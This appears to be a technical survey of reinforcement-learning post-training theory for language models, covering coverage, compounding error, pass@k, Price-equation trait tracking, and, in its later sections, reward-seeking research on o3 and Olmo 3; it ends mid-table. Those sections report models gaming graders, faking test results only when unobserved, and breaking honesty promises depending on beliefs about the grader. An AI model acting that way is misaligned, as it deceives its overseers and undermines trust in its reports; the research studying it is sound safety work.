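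If μ never produces an output that π uses, C is infinite and the old data contain no information about that output. Outputs that μ rarely produces are nearly as much of a problem. If the correct answer has probability 0.001, n samples all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only at about 3,000 samples. In general, it takes about 3/p samples to see an output of probability p at least once with 95% confidence.

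The ratio can grow exponentially with output length, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If π gives each token twice the probability that μ does, C is about 1,000 for 10 tokens and 10³⁰ for 100 tokens. Even if π's probability is only 1% higher per token, the ratio is about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. The ratio is usually less extreme for real texts, since most tokens are easy to predict and two models will largely agree on them.

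### Guarantees for data the model collects itself

A developer can avoid the ratio by measuring each model on its own outputs during training. In round t, the current model attempts a fresh prompt, and the developer records a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 before training on the attempt. Given all earlier rounds, the average of ℓₜ is the current model's expected loss, Lₜ. Hoeffding's inequality extends to such sequences, so for 10,000 attempts, the average of Lₜ over the run is within 1.4 percentage points of the average recorded loss with 95% confidence. This is the same bound as for a fixed rule on fixed data.

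This argument, known as online-to-batch conversion, covers the average model in the run, not the last one. A run that fails 5% of the time for the first nine tenths of training, then collapses and fails 95% of the time, still has an average failure rate of 14%. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) uses the same conversion, so several of its guarantees are for a model picked at random from the run. The argument also requires fresh prompts, because a model may have memorised answers to old ones.

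### Compounding error and how to avoid it

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's demonstrations. The model learns from situations the expert got into, but when it acts, its own mistakes lead it into others. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell analysed how these errors compound. Suppose the model errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, and after its first mistake it is lost for the rest of an episode of H steps. The expected number of lost steps is then about

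ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2.

With ε = 0.1% and H = 100, this comes to about 5 steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that this is a common argument for having robots carry out several actions per decision, so that they make fewer decisions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a different remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes DAgger as using a mixture of the expert and the learner to choose actions during data collection. The error ε is now measured on situations the learner itself reaches, so the learner makes about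 εH mistakes per episode. If the expert could recover from any mistake by losing at most u steps, the learner loses at most uεH steps in total. With u = 5, the learner in the example above loses 0.5 steps instead of 5. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as H and the advantage disappears.

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. According to *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student writes the responses and a teacher model supplies next-token probabilities for them. The student's mistakes may compound and lead to situations where the teacher is unreliable too. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this with agents by letting the teacher take over late in an episode, where an untrained student disagreed with it most. In every environment, the teacher did better than the student from the same point. Compounding error therefore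 doesn't fully explain why this kind of training fails.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that imitation can avoid the dependence on length without any new data from the expert. Its method minimises the log loss, −ln π(action), summed over whole demonstrations. If the expert is one of |Π| candidate policies, then with n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's episodes is at most

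2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

This distance is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible episodes. If the expert is deterministic, the chance that the learner departs from it anywhere in an episode is at most this distance. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, that chance is at most 0.34%, however long the episode is.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result, which takes the error per step as given. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from, so the error per step can fall as H grows. That benefit disappears if the policy needs separate parameters for every step, because ln|Π| then grows with H. The result also requires an expert to copy, and a developer who hopes to exceed all existing demonstrations does not have one.

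### What the starting model has to supply

Without an expert, the model has to find good outputs itself. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of outputs an algorithm samples from the number it has scored. Their policies have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β),

where φ is a fixed list of d features and training changes only θ. Coverage is the largest ratio C between the KL-penalised optimum and the reference model. For rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

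They prove that, unless an algorithm has a sizeable share of all possible outputs scored, the number of samples it needs is at least of the order of the smallest of

C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2).

In the proof, only one output is good, and the algorithm doesn't know which. It can either try values of θ blindly until one makes that output likely, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or draw about C outputs from the reference model.

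The number of scored outputs can be far smaller, because their rewards help predict the rewards of other outputs with similar features. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many samples from the reference model but requests scores only for outputs whose features are sufficiently new. Coverage therefore limits computation more than it limits the amount of feedback. The lower bound assumes that the algorithm can find outputs only by sampling from policies of this form, so it doesn't rule out help from human hints or another model's solutions.

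If the algorithm can also restart from partial outputs, the relevant ratio can be the one for a single token, provided the best policy has the same simple form at every token. The single-token ratio may be 2 when the ratio for a whole output of H tokens is 2^H.

Feedback on partial outputs has a similar benefit in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis. They also study a linear model on fixed features, with a single correct response to each prompt. If a response has 20 steps with 10 options each, training with a reward for only the final result may take on the order of 10²⁰ queries in the worst case. A reward that checks every step reduces this to about 200, ignoring other factors.

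Average accuracy hides this barrier. If the starting model gives the correct response at least 1% probability on 95% of prompts and almost none on the rest, reinforcement learning can reduce the error to about 5% with a moderate number of queries, but reducing it further may take exponentially many. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's experiments, prompts that started near zero stayed there with outcome rewards but improved with process rewards, which score each step. Those process rewards were always correct, which is hard to achieve in practice.

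Experiments with language models also show a threshold. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models only for producing a target string. A model that started with about a 3.5% probability of producing the string learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. The models also differed in size, but changing a single model's starting probability through fine-tuning had the same effect.

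The number of attempts matters as well as the starting probability. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models with GRPO and found that the best predictor of the outcome was the expected number of groups containing a success with the new action. A developer can estimate this number before training. For example, with a success rate of 0.001 and groups of 16, it takes about 630 groups to get 10 that contain a success. The fitted relation may not carry over to other settings, because it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single run could mislead in either direction.

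### Why next-token loss can mislead

A developer might expect the model with the lowest pretraining loss to be the best starting point. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why this can be wrong. Let π_D be the distribution of the pretraining data and π̂ the trained model. Their coverage profile is the share of data responses that the model makes at least N times too rare:

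Cov_N = P(π_D(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N), with y drawn from π_D.

Next-token loss depends on the average of ln(π_D/π̂), while coverage depends on how often this log ratio is large. Suppose model A makes every response 148 times rarer than it is in the data, for an average log ratio of 5. Model B matches the data on 95% of responses but makes the other 5% e⁸⁰ times rarer, for an average of 4. B has the lower loss, but with 1,000 samples per prompt it still misses 5% of responses, while A covers all of them.

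Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where a verifier picks the best of N outputs. They also show that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the loss for whole sequences is large. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, this loss grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage didn't depend on length. During one training run, the loss kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

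These theorems assume independent examples from a fixed distribution, a model family that contains that distribution, and pretraining data that include good responses to the task. They apply to best-of-N sampling and don't prove that reinforcement learning will succeed. Coverage can't be computed directly, because nobody knows the true probability of a text under π_D. For tasks with a verifier, a developer can instead compare checkpoints by how many prompts each solves within the number of samples that training will use.

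### Losing coverage during training

Policy gradient can take exponentially long to approach the best reward even when the starting model has good coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see a best output, averaged over prompts. If this number is 6, best-of-600 fails at most 1% of the time. The paper constructs a one-prompt problem where this number is at most 6 at the start, yet the time policy gradient needs to get within ε of the best reward grows at least as fast as e^(c/√ε) for some constant c.

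The reward rises throughout the first phase of training, while mediocre outputs take probability from the best one until it is exponentially rare. This is a more extreme version of the three-output example from Mei and colleagues. It happens with exact gradients and separate logits, so it isn't caused by sampling noise or shared parameters. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to get within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after coverage has collapsed.

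Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and periodically reset the reference model to the latest policy. If each stage is solved exactly, it reweights outputs by e^(r(y)/β), as before. The best output has the largest weight, so its probability never falls. In the two-answer example with β = 1, p rises from 0.2 to 0.97 in five stages. Huang and colleagues prove that for several algorithms with resets, including simplified versions of GRPO, the number of steps and samples needed depends on the starting coverage. The proofs cover models that train only a final linear layer. A drawback of resetting is that the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

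### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In 2025, researchers began to argue about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only makes existing abilities more reliable. Much of the argument rests on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, a developer draws n attempts, with n at least k, and counts the c successes. The estimate is

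pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k).

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results from one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 821 mathematics problems not used in training.

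| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the starting model limits what current methods can achieve. In a comparison of six algorithms on the same 821 problems, however, three slightly exceeded the starting model's pass@256. Distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

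ProRL (2025), an important reply from Nvidia, trained a model for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, and reported that the trained model could solve problems the starting model could not. The resets fit Huang and colleagues' theory, since they should help preserve coverage over a long run.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, later tested 20 released models, including ProRL v2, against the models they started from. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and reach. Reach is the trained model's score on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL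 v2 on physics, finishing within the limit accounted for the whole gain at the token limit used in training. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions.

This is strong evidence against large gains in reach on such problems. But all 20 models started from reasoning models that distillation had already improved, which may have left less to gain. Yang's tests also don't cover every kind of task in ProRL's training.

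Other results from 2026 point to sharpening on single-answer problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training, though the starting model solved all 29 when given up to 64 samples each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem if the test had 30 problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to prompts that the starting model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one.

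*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solvable. An overall decline in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. In the paper's experiments, training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

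The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks with many steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on programming, tool use, database queries and a navigation game. The trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, whereas Yue and colleagues had found the opposite.

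The trained agents' individual decisions were no better on average. Given the same situation as the starting model, a trained model chose the better action in 47% of cases in programming and 43% in the game. After an inserted mistake, it chose the better action about two thirds of the time and finished the programming task in 39% of attempts, compared with 23% for the starting model. With few turns allowed, the trained agents' advantage shrank or reversed, probably because they had less time to recover from errors.

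A model can gain this much without learning any new kind of step, because the success rates of individual steps multiply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success therefore falls exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. If each step is right 90% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds in about 1 of 38,000 attempts, and 256 attempts solve it less than 1% of the time. Five-step tasks succeed 59% of the time, so a model can learn from those. If this raises its reliability to 99% per step, and the improvement carries over to longer tasks, it completes the 100-step task 37% of the time. The starting model could already do every step, but a realistic number of samples would be very unlikely to include a complete solution.

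Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The starting model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained agent's individual actions than to its own. But over whole successful episodes, the log of the ratio between the trained and starting models' probabilities reached about 228, compared with 26 for the starting model's own successes. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability because it depends on exact wording as well as decisions.

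Together, these results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities on short problems with a single answer, but can make it practical to complete long tasks that the starting model would almost never finish.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A verified success in k attempts proves that the model can produce a passing output within that many attempts. Failure in all k attempts is weaker evidence, because after 256 failures the success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. A language model that samples from a softmax gives every possible text some probability, so "outside the starting model's abilities" can only mean too rare to find within a stated number of attempts.

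Selecting problems that the starting model failed to solve can also create a false appearance of improvement. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it has a 60% chance of failing in all of 256 attempts. The same model, unchanged, would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 256 attempts. Researchers who report newly solvable problems should therefore compare the trained model with a second, equally large sample from the starting model.

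When k is large, a model can also get answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would answer about 64% of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems. Of the 6 AIME problems they could judge, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 5. Programming tests are less vulnerable to guessing, because a random program almost never passes them.

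At large k, pass@k mostly reflects small success probabilities that hardly affect ordinary use. If training lowers the success rate on a problem from 2% to 0.05%, pass@1 falls by about 2 points, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 12%. That loss matters to a developer who plans another round of reinforcement learning, because the next round would learn from those rare successes, but much less to a user who takes the first answer and can't check it.

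## Tracking behaviours that the reward does not target

Reinforcement learning can change behaviours that the reward does not target. A model rewarded only for correct answers may also become more flattering or start to reason in odd language. A trait is any measurable property of outputs or activations whose average can change during training. An equation from evolutionary biology gives the exact size of the change in this average.

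### The Price equation for a training step

Let s(y) be the amount of the trait in output y. For a trait that is simply present or absent, s is 1 or 0. The trait's level T is the average of s over the model's outputs. A training step changes the probability of y from π(y) to π′(y), and the ratio

ω(y) = π′(y)/π(y)

plays the same role as the selection factor in filtering. Its average over the old model's outputs is Σ π(y)ω(y) = Σ π′(y) = 1, as long as the new model produces nothing that the old one could not.

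If the score comes from the model's own activations, the same text may also get a different score, s′(y), after the step. The new trait level is then E[ωs′], where E is an average over the old model's outputs. With Δs = s′ − s,

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s] = (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ωΔs] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The bracket is a covariance because E[ω] = 1. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The first term, selection, is positive if the step favours outputs with more of the trait. The second, transmission, is the average change in score over the new model's outputs.

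Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and the trait appears in 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct output by 1.2 and that of every incorrect output by 0.8.

| Output | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the trait | 15% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Correct, without it | 35% | 1.2 | 42% |
| Incorrect, with the trait | 5% | 0.8 | 4% |
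| Incorrect, without it | 45% | 0.8 | 36% |

The trait rises from 20% to 22%, although the reward depends only on correctness. The covariance of ω and s equals this increase of 0.02, since E[ωs] = 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and subtracting the initial 0.20 leaves 0.02.

Transmission can hide such a rise. If the trait detector uses the model's own activations and, after the step, misses a tenth of the outputs with the trait, transmission is −2.2 percentage points. The measured level then falls to 19.8% even though the trait has become more common. Scoring only the text against fixed criteria removes the transmission term.

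In this example the trait can't rise above 30%, its level when every output is correct, because the step treats all correct outputs alike. The trait can exceed that level only if training favours correct outputs with the trait over correct outputs without it. The softmax policy gradient does this if the outputs with the trait start out more likely, as with the two phrasings of the correct answer. A network may also do this because of how its parameters link different outputs.

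### Trait hitchhiking in language models

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the Price equation to GRPO in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They call it hitchhiking when training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They compare this to a Soviet experiment that bred foxes only for tameness but also produced foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats.

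The first test was a simulation in which each of 512 prompts had 16 possible answers. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. The trait was correlated with this quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Adding up the selection terms reproduced the trait's level exactly, as it must when every probability is known. Estimating the terms from samples was a more informative test. With at least 64 samples per update, the final estimate was within about half a percentage point of the true level, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

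Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", except in a control group. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition.

The test of how much the model deferred to hints used 512 new questions, each paired with two different wrong hints. The score was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint named it than when the hint named the other one. It is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

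The threshold makes sense because a model that can't do the arithmetic is right 25% of the time when it guesses among four options, but 50% of the time when it copies hints that are right half the time. Hints that are right 25% of the time carry no information, and at 10% a guesser does better by avoiding the suggested option. Copying was therefore a shortcut that earned reward during training, which makes it less like a fox's floppy ears, which did nothing to make the fox tame. The result is still worrying, because a reward for correctness alone produced almost total deference to wrong hints.

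The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. For each update, Soubki and colleagues sampled answers from the old model and computed ω from the new model's probability of giving the same answers. The test questions never appeared in training, so ω differed from 1 on them only because the model's parameters are shared between prompts, a spillover that the equation measures but does not explain.

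Finally, they tracked internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose five features that were more active in correct answers before training, five that were less active, and five unrelated to correctness. Training changed only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text always got the same score and transmission was zero.

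The first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall. Across the ten features related to correctness, the correlation between the predicted and measured change per update was 0.98.

When training could change every layer, transmission was on average 55% as large as the observed change for features associated with correct answers, and 2% as large for those associated with incorrect ones. In all three runs, one feature's average activity fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates, because selection raised it by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. A developer who watched only the average would have concluded that training was selecting against the feature.

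ω is hard to estimate when the model changes quickly. Over those three updates, a few outputs had such large ratios that 512 samples were equivalent to only 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues checked the result by sampling from both models. If A is the average old score on the old model's outputs, B the average old score on the new model's outputs, and C the average new score on those same outputs, then selection is B − A and transmission is C − B. This method needs no probability ratios, so it is better for comparing checkpoints that are far apart.

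### What a forecast needs

The Price equation is an identity that holds for any change to a model, even a random one, so the close agreement in these experiments validates the sampling method, not a theory of learning. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and call the equation an accounting mechanism, since ω can be computed only after the update. The equation is still useful for finding out whether a trait or its measurement has changed, but forecasting requires additional assumptions.

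To predict a single step, an analyst needs a rule that gives ω in advance. The natural gradient supplies one. For a small step size η, ω(y) ≈ 1 + ηA(y), where A is the advantage, and the selection term becomes

ΔT ≈ η Cov(r, s).

In the worked example, with a reward of 1 for correct outputs, this covariance is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. A step size of 0.4 gives the multipliers 1.2 and 0.8, which produce the same rise of two points.

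The ordinary policy gradient can behave differently. With a separate logit for each output,

ΔT ≈ η Σ π(y)²A(y)(s(y) − T).

Squaring the probabilities gives common outputs much more weight. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 20%, while thirty other correct answers and fifty incorrect ones have a probability of 1% each. Only the thirty less likely correct answers have the trait. The trait appears in 60% of correct outputs and in no incorrect ones, yet the sum is −0.0042, so the trait becomes rarer at first. A positive correlation with reward is therefore not enough to predict that a trait will spread.

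For a network and plain gradient ascent, the corresponding formula is

ΔT ≈ η ∇T · ∇J.

An analyst can estimate both gradients from the current model's outputs before taking the step. If J is an average over several training environments, the dot product splits into one contribution from each, which shows which environments push the trait up or down. The formula needs adjusting for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient.

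A one-step forecast can also help in setting a penalty. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λs(y) from the reward to hold down an unwanted trait. Under the natural gradient, this changes the forecast to

ΔT ≈ η[Cov(r, s) − λ Var(s)].

The variance of the trait in the worked example is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a penalty with λ = 0.31 stops the trait from increasing at that step. Accuracy then improves about 6% more slowly. The λ needed to stop the increase changes during training, and the penalty also rewards the model for hiding the trait from the detector.

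Such a penalty may reduce reward more for some traits than for others. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies the strange and seemingly nonsensical language that models sometimes develop in their written reasoning. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, checks only whether the result is right. Koller proves that RLVR permits unlimited drift in the language of the reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning does not, and that constraining the drift also constrains the expected reward. In the experiments, drift arose specifically on new reasoning tasks, where training could not just draw the target behaviour out of the starting model. Drift matters for safety because developers monitor models by reading their reasoning.

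Forecasting a whole run requires a closure, an assumption that expresses future selection terms through known quantities. The simplest closure is that the trait's rates among correct and incorrect outputs stay fixed. In the worked example, the trait's level would then be 0.1 + 0.2p at success rate p, and an analyst could calculate its whole trajectory from the accuracy curve. The internal features in Soubki and colleagues' experiment don't fit this assumption, because they levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

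Other experiments suggest that the starting model is not enough to predict how a trait will change. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns from a judge model's scores and can pick up some of the judge's traits through them. None of six quantities measured before training, such as the size of the difference between judges, reliably predicted which of the nine conditions would change the trait most. The strongest correlation was 0.27, though nine conditions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

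A likely reason is that the pressure on a trait can change direction during training. In one run, the alignment between the judge's scores and the trait was negative early on but rose to 0.28 by step 79. In the same condition, a first-order estimate of the trait's share of the updates, computed along the training path, correlated at 0.99 with the final result across four pairs of runs. Four pairs are weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that an analyst should recompute the forecast during training.

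Chance also limits forecasts. Repeated runs of Zhong's self-judging loop developed very different traits, so an analyst of a loop like this can at best predict a range of outcomes.

Forecasting from the training history may work better in simpler settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 task sequences and tested them in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. They predict an agent's behaviour in these new environments with a model they call latent policy gradients. This is a harder test than reproducing past changes, but it doesn't establish that the method works for language models.

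### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Safety researchers especially want to forecast reward-seeking, where a model thinks about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results and refrains only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. It behaves well under supervision, but might not if it expected the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

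In December 2026, Apollo Research and its co-authors introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. They verified it across different reinforcement learning pipelines. The Price equation gives the total effect of selection, whereas this framework is meant to identify the causes so that developers can act on them. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

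Variety could have this effect because it leaves fewer updates for each skill that is useful in only one environment. If a developer divides 10,000 updates equally among 10 environments, such a skill gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that transfers perfectly between environments benefits from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, turned this idea into a toy model. With probability p the model reasons about reward and earns R on average. Otherwise it relies on skills specific to the environment and earns L. The expected reward is

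J = pR + (1 − p)L.

Gradient ascent raises p in proportion to R − L, so the advantage of reward-seeking disappears if the local skills catch up first. The post gives each quantity its own learning speed and lets progress in one environment carry over to others. It finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to win. The boundary is roughly a straight line when the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

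A simplified case shows where the line comes from. Suppose there are N similar environments, reward-seeking transfers fully between them, and local skills do not transfer at all. Reward-seeking earns a constant 0.9, while local skill starts at 0.5 and improves. If p and L are softmax probabilities with equal learning speeds, then

dp/dt = N p²(1 − p)²(0.9 − L) and dL/dt = (1 − p)L²(1 − L)².

While p is small, 1/p falls at the rate N(0.9 − L), so it falls by about 1.76N in total before local skill reaches 0.9. For p to become large in that time, N must be at least about 1/(1.76p₀), where p₀ is the starting value of p.

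| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed for it to reach 50% before local skill catches up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 58 |
| 0.1% | 570 |
| 0.01% | 5,700 |

Different rewards and learning speeds would change the numbers but not the inverse relationship, which follows from the extra factor of p in the policy gradient. The same factor makes rare correct answers slow to learn. With the natural gradient, ln p would grow at a steady rate, and the required number of environments would increase only with the logarithm of 1/p₀.

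The most doubtful assumption is that reward-seeking transfers better than the alternatives. Arithmetic and careful planning are also useful in many environments, so variety should strengthen them too. If these skills let a model solve tasks as reliably as thinking about the grader does, R − L is zero and there is no pressure towards reward-seeking. The toy model also treats every output as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that local skills don't help a model that is seeking reward. The post presents the effect of variety as a hypothesis and recommends testing the toy model on language models built for the purpose.

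The toy model leaves out another possible effect of variety. Developers often vary the training tasks so that a misleading shortcut stops working on some of them. This may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards earns a high reward on all of them.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that tries to help its users give the same answer whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether their behaviour changed to match.

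They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer, never how a model behaves, so the copies cannot simply imitate an example. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use the first style, the measure is

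ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the user's. The grader and user need opposing preferences because a model that learns only about the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. Højmark and colleagues found that models often made this inference in early tests with documents about only one party.

They tested the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

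They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints, so later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to invented documents in general.

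In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

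Counting explicit mentions of graders might have missed this trend, because the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at similar rates (30–32% of transcripts) on Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking evaluations. An analyst could track such mentions with the Price equation, since they are visible in the text. But the equation can't be applied directly to the model's sensitivity to its beliefs, because no single output shows how the model would have acted if it had believed something else.

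Reward hacking may strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards increased its average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not appear. This is evidence against the idea that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but only weak evidence against the o3 finding, because o3 is a different model with different training. Other researchers can repeat the Olmo experiment because vigji published the code, the documents and every evaluation output. Outsiders can't check the o3 result in the same way without access to OpenAI's checkpoints.

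Meinke, who co-authored the o3 study, wrote two days after the Olmo post that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Models from other developers provide some support for this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The tendency is therefore not unique to o3, but the Olmo result makes "convergently" too strong for RLVR-trained models in general.

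The difference between o3 and Olmo 3 would fit the toy scaling law if o3's training was more varied or if reward-seeking was more common in its starting model. But many other differences, such as model size and training length, could also explain it. A better test would be to train copies of one open model on different numbers of environments, with the same total compute, and measure reward-seeking in each copy.

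## Comparing the theory's assumptions with a real training pipeline

A real training run may break many of the conditions these tools depend on. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is good for checking them because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage in *Olmo 3* and release the data, code and checkpoints. An analyst could repeat most of these checks on the newer pipelines described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), because those also come with a checkpoint for each stage.

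### Where the data depend on the model

Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, goes through six stages.

| Stage | Training data | Dependence on Olmo 3 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | None |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, including reasoning written by other models | Only through the choice of mixture |
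| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | None |
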